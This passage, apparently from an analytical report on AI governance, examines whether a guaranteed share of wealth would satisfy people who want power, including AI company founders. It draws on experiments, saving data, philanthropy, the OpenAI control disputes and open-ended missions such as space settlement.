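Studies of students and online volunteers can show that these motives exist and are common, but they can't show that independence would satisfy a president or the head of an AI company, who may belong to the minority that enjoys influence. The experiments also involved brief tasks and small sums. If someone's desire for power fades after an hour of feeling independent, that doesn't show they would give up power as great as control of an army.

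The guarantee also has to be believable. Rulers have usually needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, which gives those people some protection. Bostrom and colleagues point out that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without wide support from the public or the elite. Its members could keep more of the country's output and control citizens more closely. Someone who wants only independence would have reason to distrust a guarantee from such a regime, and might try to control the security systems first.

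### Why wealth does not buy out the wish for power

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in *Power* (1938) that once individuals and communities are moderately comfortable, they pursue power rather than wealth. If he was right, abundance would end many quarrels over money, but people would still quarrel over who makes decisions.

Economists call a good *rivalrous* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Final authority over people is rivalrous, because two rulers can't both have the last word on the same matter. If each of 100 people wants the last word over everyone on Earth, at most one of them can have it, and making them all a thousand times richer wouldn't change that. More people could be in charge of something if the population grew or if authority were divided by place and subject. Dividing it would help someone who wants to run a town, but not someone who wants to run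 everything.

Great wealth can even make people less willing to sell power. Suppose a person whose wealth today is 1 would give up 8% of it for a position of command. The table shows what share of a larger fortune the same person would give up if the position's utility to them stayed the same.

| Utility from wealth | At 10 times today's wealth | At 1,000 times today's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, γ = 2 | 47% | 99% |
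| Logarithmic, γ = 1 | 8% | 8% |
| Linear, γ = 0 | 0.8% | 0.008% |

The 8% is close to the average that Gomez-Martinez and Herz's power-seekers paid, but they gave up part of a small payment, not part of everything they owned, so the table only illustrates the mechanism. A person with linear utility is easy to buy out because each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Someone who needs only a small share to satisfy their private wants has almost nothing left to buy, so even a mild taste for power can decide what they do with a fortune. An actor can therefore be satiable in wealth and still refuse a guaranteed share that comes without power.

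Wealth buys power today partly because other people need wages, and a guaranteed share for everyone would weaken that need. Suppose obeying an employer lowers the utility of a person with γ = 2 by 0.05. With wealth of 1, they would accept the job for about 5% more wealth. With wealth of 1,000, no amount of extra money could raise their utility by more than 0.001, so no wage would persuade them. Some people would still follow a leader out of admiration or shared belief. Anyone who wanted to rule the rest would need force, or control over something that money couldn't buy elsewhere.

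### Leaders who leave and leaders who stay

National leaders have had far more power than any experiment could offer, and their behaviour doesn't fit a single type. George Washington declined a third term as US president in 1796, when no law limited him to two. Nelson Mandela left the South African presidency in 1999 after one term, though the constitution allowed a second. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, which let Xi Jinping stay on. In 2020, Russia changed its constitution so that Vladimir Putin's earlier terms no longer counted toward the term limit.

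Staying in office is weak evidence that a leader loves power for its own sake. A former ruler may face prosecution, exile or worse, so even one who wants only safety and independence has a reason to stay. Others stay to finish a programme they believe in. Leaving is better evidence of a limited appetite for power, but only if the leader could have stayed and gave up real influence. Putin, for example, left the presidency in 2008 when he reached the term limit, but stayed in government as prime minister and returned as president in 2012.

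Russell, quoted by Gomez-Martinez and Herz, suggested another way to tell the motives apart. A politician who wants power as a means first wants certain measures enacted and then seeks the position to enact them, while one who wants power as an end adopts whatever programme seems most likely to succeed. A leader who changes programme whenever it helps them win office therefore seems more likely to want power for its own sake, although a democratic politician may also change course because voters have changed their minds.

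Selection can favour people who enjoy influence, just as it can favour people with unlimited wants, and even a slight advantage can build up over a career. Suppose that 41.4% of people enjoy influence for its own sake, as in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, and that they are 1.5 times as likely as everyone else (an invented figure) to advance at each of four steps towards high office. They would then make up about 78% of those who reach the top.

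Gomez-Martinez and Herz also found that people with a stronger taste for power viewed strong leaders and army rule more favourably, and democracy less favourably. These participants also put less weight on equality when dividing money between others. The researchers measured attitudes, not how participants would govern, but the results suggest that people who most enjoy holding office may be the least willing to accept limits on their power.

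Differences in how long leaders stay in office create a further bias. If one leader in three stays for 20 years and the others leave after eight, about 56% of the leaders in office at any given moment will be those who stay for 20. When advanced AI arrives, leaders who cling to power will therefore make up a larger share of those in office than of everyone who has ever held office.

Parties, courts and voters can work against this bias by rejecting candidates who seem too hungry for power. Fehr and colleagues think their results strengthen the case for term limits, because sitting politicians have an advantage in elections and may want to stay longer than is good for the country. A term limit doesn't require anyone to know a leader's motives, which leaders have good reason to hide.

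### Commanding machines instead of people

Obedient AI systems could give people many of the things they can now get only through power over others. A person with capable machines could build a house, run a laboratory or defend a legal claim without persuading anyone to help. This could suit people who want control over their own lives better than high office would, since a president has to deal with rivals, allies and voters.

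It is less clear that machines would satisfy someone who wants influence over people. When Pikulina and Tergiman replaced the anonymous partner with a charity, almost nobody still paid for power alone, although they could choose from the same range of amounts. The preference for power also virtually disappeared when paying meant that a computer would set the partner's pay at random. The participants who wanted power apparently wanted to decide directly what happened to a particular person. If so, a machine with nothing to gain or lose would be a poor replacement.

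But a charity's money also affects people, though less directly, so the result may depend on how personal the relationship feels. An AI system that talks, remembers and appears to care could feel much more like a person than a charity does. Repeating the experiment with an AI system as the partner would test this more directly.

Perfect obedience might be a drawback for someone who wants power. One long-standing definition of power, which Gomez-Martinez and Herz trace to the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the ability to impose an outcome when interests conflict. A machine that only ever wants what its user wants has no conflicting interests. Someone who enjoys getting their way against resistance might therefore prefer systems built to resist and then give in. If those systems had interests of their own, this would protect people from being ruled by subjecting other minds to that rule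 instead.

The supply of machines to command could grow with the economy, unlike the supply of people to rule. If commanding machines satisfied the desire for power, a person content with a household of obedient machines would be resource-satiable, but anyone who wanted to command as many minds as possible would become resource-hungry, because each additional computer could run more minds.

Obedient machines can also help their owner rule unwilling people. A would-be ruler who accepts an army of robots instead of a country may use the robots to take over the country. Offering such machines as a substitute for power over people is safe only if they can't give their owner power over anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

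## The very rich and the founders of AI companies

The people who paid for power in those experiments were students and online volunteers, and the richest people in the happiness surveys were mostly modest millionaires. The founders of the leading AI companies, by contrast, can already afford any private life they like. How they use their remaining money and their votes is some evidence of what else they want.

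### Why fortunes outgrow what anyone could spend

Around 2000, press accounts put Bill Gates's fortune at $40 billion. Carroll (2000) points out in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* that with a 10% return, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day just to stop getting richer. Buying houses, paintings or sports teams wouldn't have helped much, because the buyer still owns something of value.

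Economists usually explain saving with the *life-cycle model*, in which people save while they work and spend the money in retirement. Carroll compared a simulation of this model with surveys of American households. The richest 1% owned far more, relative to their normal income, than the model predicts, even when the simulated households cared as much about spending in old age as about spending now.

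Retired people who mean to use up their money could also buy annuities, which pay an income until death. If state pensions and home equity are counted as annuities, households over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in annuities on average, but the richest 1% held only 10%. The rich may hold so little in annuities because annuities are a poor deal, or because they want cash for a medical emergency. Even so, the model predicts that they will run down their wealth by about age 80, and on average they don't.

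There is little evidence for the alternative explanation that the rich keep saving for their children. Only 2% of the richest households in a 1992 survey called leaving an inheritance their main reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. None of the wealthy old people without children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, compared with 23% of those with children. The childless group was small, since only about a tenth of elderly couples are childless. But tax records of people who died in 1982 support the same conclusion, since the childless left about as much on average as parents did.

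Carroll concludes that rich people value wealth itself, or something that comes with owning it. In his worked example, a person divides a lifetime's wealth w between spending c and the wealth they keep, so as to make the following as large as possible:

U = −1/c + ln(w − c + 1)

The first term is bounded, with γ = 2. The second is logarithmic, so its marginal value falls more slowly. Someone with wealth of 1 or less spends everything, while someone with 10 keeps 71% and someone with 1,000 keeps 97%. A mild liking for wealth is enough to produce this pattern if it persists after the wish to consume has weakened, just as a weak linear motive can become dominant once a person is rich.

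But high saving doesn't show that a person would always want more. In the table, the spending term stays the same and only the shape of the wealth motive changes. The last column covers the earlier choice between a certain 1,000 and a gamble that pays 2,000 or leaves the loser with 1.

| Utility from wealth kept | Share kept from a fortune of 1,000,000 | Value of a fortune of 1,000, as a share of the value of 1,000,000 | Chance of winning needed to gamble |
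|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, γ = 1.5 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Logarithmic, as in Carroll's example | 99.9% | 53% | 92% |
| Linear | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

All three people leave almost their whole fortune unspent, but the first would be content with a thousandth of it and would hardly ever gamble, while the last would gamble at odds only slightly better than even. Data on saving can show that some motive for keeping wealth fades more slowly than the desire to consume, but not whether that motive is ever satisfied.

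Such data also cannot identify the motive. Carroll quotes rich people who gave different ones. The oil magnate H. L. Hunt called money a way of keeping score, but also thought that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his fortune in ships and railways, said that giving away the surplus meant giving away the control. Others said they were building a fortune for charity. Carroll says these motives are interchangeable for a study of saving. The differences matter in a bargain, however, because a guaranteed share might suit the philanthropist but would do nothing for someone who uses money to keep score and would have to stay second.

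Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson also failed the simplest test of a satiable appetite for wealth, which is to stop at an amount set in advance. Each promised himself that he would retire at a certain level of wealth but kept going after he reached it. But Carnegie gave away over 90% of his fortune before he died, so keeping it can't have been his main goal.

### Saving by not selling

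*Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) gives the best-known American figures on saving by the rich. In the survey that covered the largest number of wealthy households, the median saving rate between 1983 and 1989 was 1% of income for the bottom fifth of earners, 24% for the top fifth, 37% for the top 5% and 51% for the top 1%.

Dynan and colleagues find more support than Carroll does for two conventional motives for saving, namely bequests and caution about illness and lost income. When they simulated a high-income household with both motives, it saved about 18% of its income during working life, which matches what one of their other surveys found for the top fifth. However, the simulated household earned $78,666 a year, and billionaires may have different motives.

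These saving rates count all growth in a household's wealth, so if someone's shares rise by $1 million and they do nothing, the $1 million counts as saving. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2021) separates saving out of income from gains in asset prices. It uses Norwegian tax records, which cover the whole population because Norway taxes both income and wealth. Between 2005 and 2015, households set aside about 7% of their income whether they were moderately well off or very rich. Once rising asset prices were included, the saving rate of the richest 1% was about 50%, mainly because they kept assets that had gone up in value.

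The effect is far larger for a founder. One might receive $10 million a year, spend $9 million of it, and own shares worth $100 billion that rise by 20%. This founder actively saves 10% of their income, as many teachers do, but the standard measure gives a saving rate of more than 99.9%. That rate does not measure how much the founder wants more wealth.

Inertia may therefore account for some of what looks like a hunger for wealth. Selling a house is expensive and slow, and some people pay little attention to asset prices or treat paper gains as different from income. Fagereng and colleagues think such explanations are plausible but would produce equal saving rates at every level of wealth only by coincidence. They prefer the explanation that asset prices can rise because interest rates and other returns have fallen, not because the assets pay more. A landlord whose flat doubles in price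 while the rent stays the same has no more income to spend, and so little reason to sell.

They tested this on households that got a larger share of their income from capital gains. Standard theory predicts that people would sell enough to cut their active saving by one krone for each krone of gains if the gains came from higher payouts, but that active saving would fall only slightly if the gains came from falling returns. It fell by about 0.09 kroner per krone of gains.

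That account works less well for the founder of an AI company. The shares of such a company usually rise because investors expect much higher profits, and the same theory then predicts that the owner will sell some and live better. A founder who doesn't sell must have some other reason, which could be a taste for wealth or power, tax, confidence in the company, or inertia. The Norwegian data can't show which, partly because they are least reliable for the very richest. The tax authorities value private businesses at roughly their book value, so the data show no gains on much of the wealth of the top 0.1%.

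Some rich people do actively save more. When Norwegian households are ranked by income instead of wealth, those at the top put aside a clearly larger share. In one of Dynan and colleagues' surveys, active saving rose from 1% in the bottom fifth to about 14% in the top fifth. *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, a 2025 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compares Americans' wealth with their lifetime earnings. Without capital gains, the ratio of wealth to earnings is flat for most people but still higher in the top tenth. So appetite for more wealth probably explains part of the growth of large fortunes, but much less than the headline saving rates suggest.

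### What billionaires give away

Billionaires' giving is better evidence of their preferences than their holdings, because giving requires a decision. Forethought's estimate that billionaires give away 6% of their income is rough. It divides about $50 billion a year in gifts by $800 billion a year in income, which assumes a 5% return after inflation on total wealth of about $16 trillion. Nobody counts billionaires' gifts directly, so Forethought infers the $50 billion from the estimated $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, and Forethought assumes that they give in the same proportion as the rest.

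Bostrom and colleagues give a more flattering number. In a footnote on their basic income, they remark that 5% is half the average rate at which the ten richest Americans give, which puts that rate at about 10%. They cite no source and don't state what it is a percentage of. The base matters a great deal. Take a person with $100 billion who gives away $500 million a year and spends another $500 million on themselves:

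- They give 0.5% of their wealth each year.
- They give 10% of their income, if the return is 5%.
- They give 50% of everything they pay out.
- After 20 years, their gifts add up to 10% of the fortune they started with.

The ten richest Americans at the time also included Gates and Warren Buffett, who have given far more than most billionaires, so the two estimates may not conflict.

Forethought guesses that gifts make up 20% to 50% of what billionaires pay out, since they reinvest most of their income. That would make them fairly generous relative to what they consume, but it would still need explaining why they leave so much unspent. Even after gifts and spending, their fortunes would double about every 16 to 21 years.

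The Giving Pledge shows that someone can be sincerely generous and still get richer. Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched it in 2010, asking very wealthy people to promise more than half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. The promise is moral and not legally binding. A signatory with $10 billion that grows by 5% a year, who gives nothing for 30 years, will die with $43 billion and can keep the promise by leaving $22 billion to charity. Growing wealth therefore doesn't prove bad faith, but signing the pledge doesn't prove much about what the person wants while alive either, since someone who enjoys control can sign and still keep control of the money for decades.

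If billionaires became a thousand times richer and gave away the same share of their income as they do now, they would give $50 trillion a year, or about $6,000 for every person alive today. Whether the money would reach those people depends on what the givers care about.

### Who is left in charge

The economists Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley found in 2011 that most small business owners don't want their businesses to grow. A plumber who works alone may want to be their own boss and choose their own hours, and running a company with 500 employees would interfere with both.

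The heads of the largest AI companies have passed through several stages that tend to filter out people who want only a comfortable life. They wanted to build something large, found investors who demanded growth, and stayed when they could have sold. In 2006, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, then 22, refused Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion for Facebook. A founder who wanted only a comfortable life would probably have accepted.

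As with national leaders, the founders least willing to leave make up a growing share of those still in charge. If a fifth of founders want more than any sale could give them, and 2% of this group leave each year compared with 10% of the others (invented rates), the group will make up 37% of the founders still in charge after ten years and 58% after twenty.

A good objection to this is that founders no longer have to leave in order to be comfortable. Someone with a $10 billion stake can sell 1% of it for $100 million and keep working. If founders can satisfy their private wants without leaving, then staying shows only that they prefer the job to whatever else they might do. They may find the work interesting, feel loyal to their staff or believe in the product. The filter may therefore remove few people who already have enough money, though it still removes those who no longer want to run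 a company.

Noam Wasserman, who has studied founders for many years, finds that they often give up value to keep control. A founder might have to choose between half of a company worth $20 million and a tenth of one worth $500 million, because growth takes outside investors and experienced managers, who both want a say. The second stake is worth five times as much, so a founder who chooses the first isn't trying to get as rich as possible.

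Many founders who insist on control probably end up with small companies. But some of the founders who matter most for AI kept control of large ones, because investors were so eager to buy in that they accepted shares with fewer votes or none. We know less about whether these founders would give up control or size, since they have seldom had to choose.

### Money and votes

A few public decisions separate the two, and Zuckerberg's are the clearest. He owns roughly 13% of Meta, Facebook's parent company, but has a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. In 2015 he and Priscilla Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. That raised Vanderbilt's problem, since giving away the shares would eventually mean giving up control.

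In 2016, Facebook proposed a new class of non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg part with most of his wealth and keep control of the company. Some shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before the trial. He said the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy and still keep voting control for at least 20 years. He justified the original plan by saying that a company led by its founder could take a longer view.

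This suggests that his desire for money is satiable and his desire for control of his company is much less so. But the plan wouldn't have required him to give up anything he meant to keep, so it doesn't show how much he would sacrifice for control. His refusal of Yahoo's offer is also hard to interpret now, because keeping the company made him far richer than selling it would have.

In January 2024, Elon Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the shareholder votes. He said this would give him influence but still let others overrule him. Without it, he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla. He said he would accept a second class of shares with extra votes, but understood that Delaware law ruled this out for a company already on the stock market.

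In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a share award for Elon Musk that could be worth about $1 trillion if the company reaches a market value of $8.5 trillion and meets a series of operating targets. Musk had told investors a few weeks earlier that he didn't intend to spend the money, but wanted a strong influence over the "robot army" that Tesla was planning to build.

On paper he does well on two of the tests. He named an amount, and he was willing to take votes without the money, which suggests that he meant what he said about influence. The award can't confirm this because it gives him both money and votes. It is also debatable whether 25% leaves others able to overrule him. If holders of 70% of the remaining shares vote, opponents need about 74% of those votes to defeat him.

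Sam Altman is the opposite case, with great influence over OpenAI but no direct stake in it. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that he owned no equity in the company, was paid enough for health insurance and did the job because he loved it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, he again received no shares. Investors valued the company at $500 billion at the time, so a 1% stake would have been worth $5 billion.

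Forgoing that much is good evidence against a simple hunger for money, though weaker than it appears, because Altman was already wealthy from other investments and some of the companies he invested in, such as Reddit, do business with OpenAI. It also doesn't show whether he wants power, since a person who cares mainly about running the company could make the same choice. His influence evidently didn't depend on owning shares, since OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 and he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to resign.

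Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge does not cover their power. A founder worth $10 billion would still have $2 billion, so giving away the rest would barely affect their comfort. The pledge suggests that the founders' private wants are satiable and that they know it, but the causes they give to may always be able to use more resources.

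The pledge also does not change each founder's influence over the company. How much others should rely on the pledge depends on whether anyone can enforce it and how soon the founders give. Giving early, while the shares might still multiply in value, would be a more convincing sacrifice than giving later.

### The struggle over OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had to discuss control openly with one another in 2017, when they were considering whether to turn their charity into a company or attach one to it. The emails from these discussions are better evidence than most because the writers weren't addressing the public. But the parties published them during a dispute, and each side chose what to stress.

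According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the equity, control of the board and the post of chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk's own emails confirm part of this. He wrote that he would unequivocally control the company at first, but that this would change quickly as it took on more directors.

In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Musk had said that he didn't want this, but the negotiations had persuaded Sutskever and Brockman that control was extremely important to him. Sutskever told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered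 so much to him, and that his reasons for wanting it had changed.

Musk replied that he had had enough. He said the others could leave and start something of their own or carry on as a charity, and that he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

His later lawsuit was about money as well as control. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into giving $38 million to what he thought was a charity, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). After three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland, California, rejected his claims on 18 May 2026. It found that he had sued too late and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

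The jury's role was advisory, according to the German broadcaster DW, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the case, saying that substantial evidence supported the verdict. The jury had to decide whether any harm occurred before certain dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third.

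Musk said he would appeal, according to the Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*. He maintains that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that the only open question is when. No court has confirmed this allegation or OpenAI's claim that Musk sued to hurt a competitor. A ruling about deadlines would have been about as likely whatever any of these men wanted, so it is very weak evidence of their motives.

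The emails are more informative and suggest fear as well as ambition. Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI. Musk had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, might create one, and Sutskever and Brockman now worried that Musk might. Each could want control to keep someone else from having it, much as two states can arm against each other without either wanting the other's land.

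Musk's assurance that his control would be temporary didn't settle the matter. A person of good faith would offer such a limit, but it is also easy to promise, and whoever controlled the company at first would have been well placed to delay the change. A larger payment wouldn't have helped either side. Anyone on either side who sought control out of fear would have needed a structure in which nobody, themselves included, could take it. Offering such a structure would also have tested whether any of them wanted control for its own sake.

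## Missions and ideologies without a stopping point

Several founders of AI companies say they want money or control for a mission, such as Musk's city on Mars. If they are sincere, whether a guaranteed share of resources would satisfy them depends on how much the mission could use.

### Three kinds of mission

A mission with a *finishing line* aims at a result that people can reach and check, such as eradicating a disease. Once nobody can catch the disease, extra money adds nothing to the mission.

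An *upkeep* mission aims to keep something going, such as a nature reserve or the rites of a faith. It never ends, but it needn't cost more as the world gets richer. If a reserve costs $10 million a year, a $250 million endowment earning 4% after inflation will pay for it indefinitely. Upkeep becomes expensive mainly when someone threatens what is being protected, because the cost of defending it depends on how strong the attacker is.

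A *scaling* mission always achieves more with more resources. Examples include settling as much of space as possible and using as much energy as possible. Finishing-line and upkeep missions are usually resource-satiable, while scaling missions are resource-hungry.

Small differences in wording can determine whether a mission has a stopping point. A church that wants to convert everyone now alive has about 8 billion people to reach, which is a large but finite task. If it instead wants as many believers as possible, it also has reason to want more people to be born, and could use whatever resources would support them.

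### What organisations do at the finishing line

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and thousands of volunteers joined. In 1954, researchers tested Jonas Salk's vaccine in a trial with nearly two million children. The trial cost over $17 million, or more than $211 million in 2026 dollars, according to *Polio Vaccine* (2026), a history from the American Association of Immunologists. On 12 April 1955, the researchers announced that the vaccine worked.

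Journalists immediately asked Basil O'Connor, the foundation's president, what it would do next. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled him answering that mental health was the country's greatest problem and that the foundation was considering moving into that field. In 1958 it chose birth defects and arthritis instead. It still exists as the March of Dimes and now works on the health of mothers and babies.

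The sociologist David Sills studied the foundation while it was still deciding what to do next, and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. The book raised the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job, according to Engage Journal's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*. Sociologists call the foundation's solution *goal succession*, the replacement of an achieved goal with a new one.

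Goal succession can be good for the public. The foundation had a famous name and a national network of volunteers, and dissolving it would have wasted both. But goal succession also lets an organisation stay resource-hungry even if each of its missions is finite. If someone had won the foundation's consent to a bargain by paying for the end of polio, they would have faced a new request three years later.

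The last part of a finite mission can also take much longer than the rest. In 1988, the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners set out to eradicate polio worldwide. They cut cases by more than 99%, but AAI's history still described the result as only "near-eradication" in 2026.

The smallpox campaign shows that a programme can close once it meets its goal. WHO stepped up the campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after independent commissions had verified this country by country. Governments then stopped routine vaccination and the campaign wound down. WHO itself carried on, and took up polio eradication in 1988.

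Closing a whole organisation is rarer. The Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the duty-free retailer Chuck Feeney, gave away about $8 billion and shut down in 2020. The problems it worked on, including poor health and poverty, were far from solved, but Feeney and its directors had decided to spend everything in his lifetime. An organisation with a limitless mission can therefore behave as if it were satiable if it adopts and keeps to a stopping rule that doesn't depend on the mission.

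### From Mars to the universe

In January 2026, SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion restricted shares. He gets all of them only if the company reaches a market value of $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Fortune (2026) reports that his existing stake was worth roughly $700 billion at the valuation expected for the company's stock-market listing.

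That stake is almost nine times the $80 billion he reportedly wanted for the city in 2017. It is in shares, not cash, and he would have to give up control to sell them. A city may also need far more money than he once thought. But he has passed the figure without slowing his pursuit of more, which counts against him on the test of whether an actor names an amount that would be enough.

The award reveals less than its size suggests. If SpaceX reached $7.5 trillion, Musk's existing shares would be worth about $3 trillion, with or without a colony, and the award would add about a fifth. He also held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026), so others probably didn't impose the colony condition on him.

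Musk's stated aims extend beyond Mars. When SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, he wrote that data centres in space would pay for bases on the Moon, a civilisation on Mars and "ultimately expansion to the Universe" (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX also asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites, which it described as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization" (Fortune, 2026). In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by the energy they use, with a level II civilisation using the entire energy output of its star.

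How much Musk would need to be satisfied depends on why he wants to settle other worlds. One of his reasons is insurance against a disaster on Earth, and insurance has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose each settlement can survive alone and has a 10% chance of perishing in some period, independently of the others. With two settlements, the chance of losing everything is 1%. With six it is one in a million, so a seventh would add almost nothing. But if he wants consciousness to spread as widely as possible, each new settlement is worth as much as the one before, however many there already are.

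His conduct supports the claim that he cares about Mars, though it doesn't show which reason matters more. He founded SpaceX in 2002, when starting a rocket company was a risky way to get rich, and has run it ever since. In 2017 he planned to land people on Mars in 2024. Missing that date shows over-optimism, or a taste for publicity, more than insincerity. But Mars is evidently not his only expensive aim. In 2022 he led the $44 billion purchase of Twitter, which cost over half the sum he had reportedly wanted for the city and did little to bring it closer.

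### A trillion people and endless growth

Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has said for years that he would like a trillion people to live in the solar system, because humanity would then have "a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins". He said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for Blue Origin. That was a serious commitment, but only a little over 1% of his wealth at the time. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

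*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, began in 2022 with a few mostly pseudonymous writers, among them the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argued that life and intelligence tend to capture ever more energy, and that people should speed this process up. They professed "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so machines could continue the process without humans. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, takes up similar themes and proposes raising everyone to the US level of energy use, then increasing that a thousandfold.

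These aims would need enormously different amounts of power, though they sound equally vast. The table compares each aim with the Sun's output, assuming 100 kilowatts for each settler, about ten times what an American uses now. The 100 terawatts in the second row is another target in Musk's pay package, according to Developments Today's *SpaceX’s pay package turns a long-standing slogan into a formal corporate milestone*.

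| Aim | Power needed, in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| A million people on Mars | 0.1 | 1 part in 4 quadrillion |
| SpaceX's target for computing in space | 100 | 1 part in 4 trillion |
| Andreessen's thousandfold increase, for 8 billion people | 80,000 | 1 part in 5 billion |
| Bezos's trillion people | 100,000 | 1 part in 4 billion |
| Kardashev level II | 380 trillion | All of it |
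| As much energy as possible | No amount is enough | More than all of it |

Taken literally, Bezos's wish is resource-satiable, since it would take less than a billionth of the output of one star. Even level II would leave the galaxy's other hundred billion or more stars untouched, but it would use up the only star that anyone can reach soon.

These people may care less about the numbers than about the growth. Bezos has argued that if energy demand keeps rising by about 3% a year, Earth will run short within a few centuries, and people will have to choose between rationing and moving into space. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If that grew by 3% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,030 years.

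Someone who cares about how long such growth can last is relatively easy to satisfy. With half of the Sun, growth would hit its limit 23 years earlier, a loss of about 2%. With a thousandth of the Sun, it could continue for about 800 years. This person values resources logarithmically, because each doubling of resources adds 23 years of growth. By contrast, someone who values the total energy used would lose half the value if they had only half of the Sun.

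Accelerationists are hard to judge by their conduct. Putting "e/acc" in an online profile requires no sacrifice. Verdon has founded a company that designs AI chips and Andreessen invests in technology, which fits their beliefs but would also make sense for someone who only wanted to get rich. Better evidence would be an accelerationist giving up profit or personal safety to speed up growth, or accepting a permanent limit on growth.

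In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. Altman added that he loved "technological acceleration" but loved people more, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would apply to how intelligent machines are, so they wouldn't cap the energy or the number of computers a company could use.

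Some moral views are also resource-hungry. If the value of the world grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, every star left unsettled is a loss. Forethought points out that, on this view, the fall in family size over the past two centuries arguably looks like an enormous loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the US population would now exceed a billion. Someone who held only this view would want all available resources, but few people with such sympathies live by them alone, and most don't have as many children as they can. Many other ideals are equally resource-hungry, and someone who valued galaxy-sized monuments would want the same stars for a different purpose.

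### A mission that someone else could complete

A mission can be satiable in a different way if its holder doesn't mind who carries it out. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, which is a very unusual promise for a company. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

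An organisation that cared only about the mission should find this promise easy to keep, but even a fairly weak desire to be the one to build AGI could lead it to break the promise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI would turn out well with a probability of 80% if OpenAI helped the leading project and 70% if it kept racing. If OpenAI cared only about a good outcome for humanity, it would help. But suppose it also valued being first and had an even chance of winning the race. It would then keep racing if being first were worth more than a fifth as much to it as a good outcome for humanity.

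OpenAI also decides when the promise applies, because it would judge whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was ahead. The same Charter says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, and as long as it is, it can argue that no rival has come close to AGI first.

The promise nearly disappeared when OpenAI reorganised its business, as the company's December 2024 proposal didn't mention it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California then pressed for changes, and the new for-profit company had to adopt the Charter's principles, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the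 reorganisation, welcomed the concession but noted that the promise doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation.

In April 2026, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for OpenAI that didn't include the Charter's promise. He wrote only that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* and pointed out how striking the omission is. But OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the Charter, which stayed on its website. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company that September to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to explain how it had prepared to keep it.

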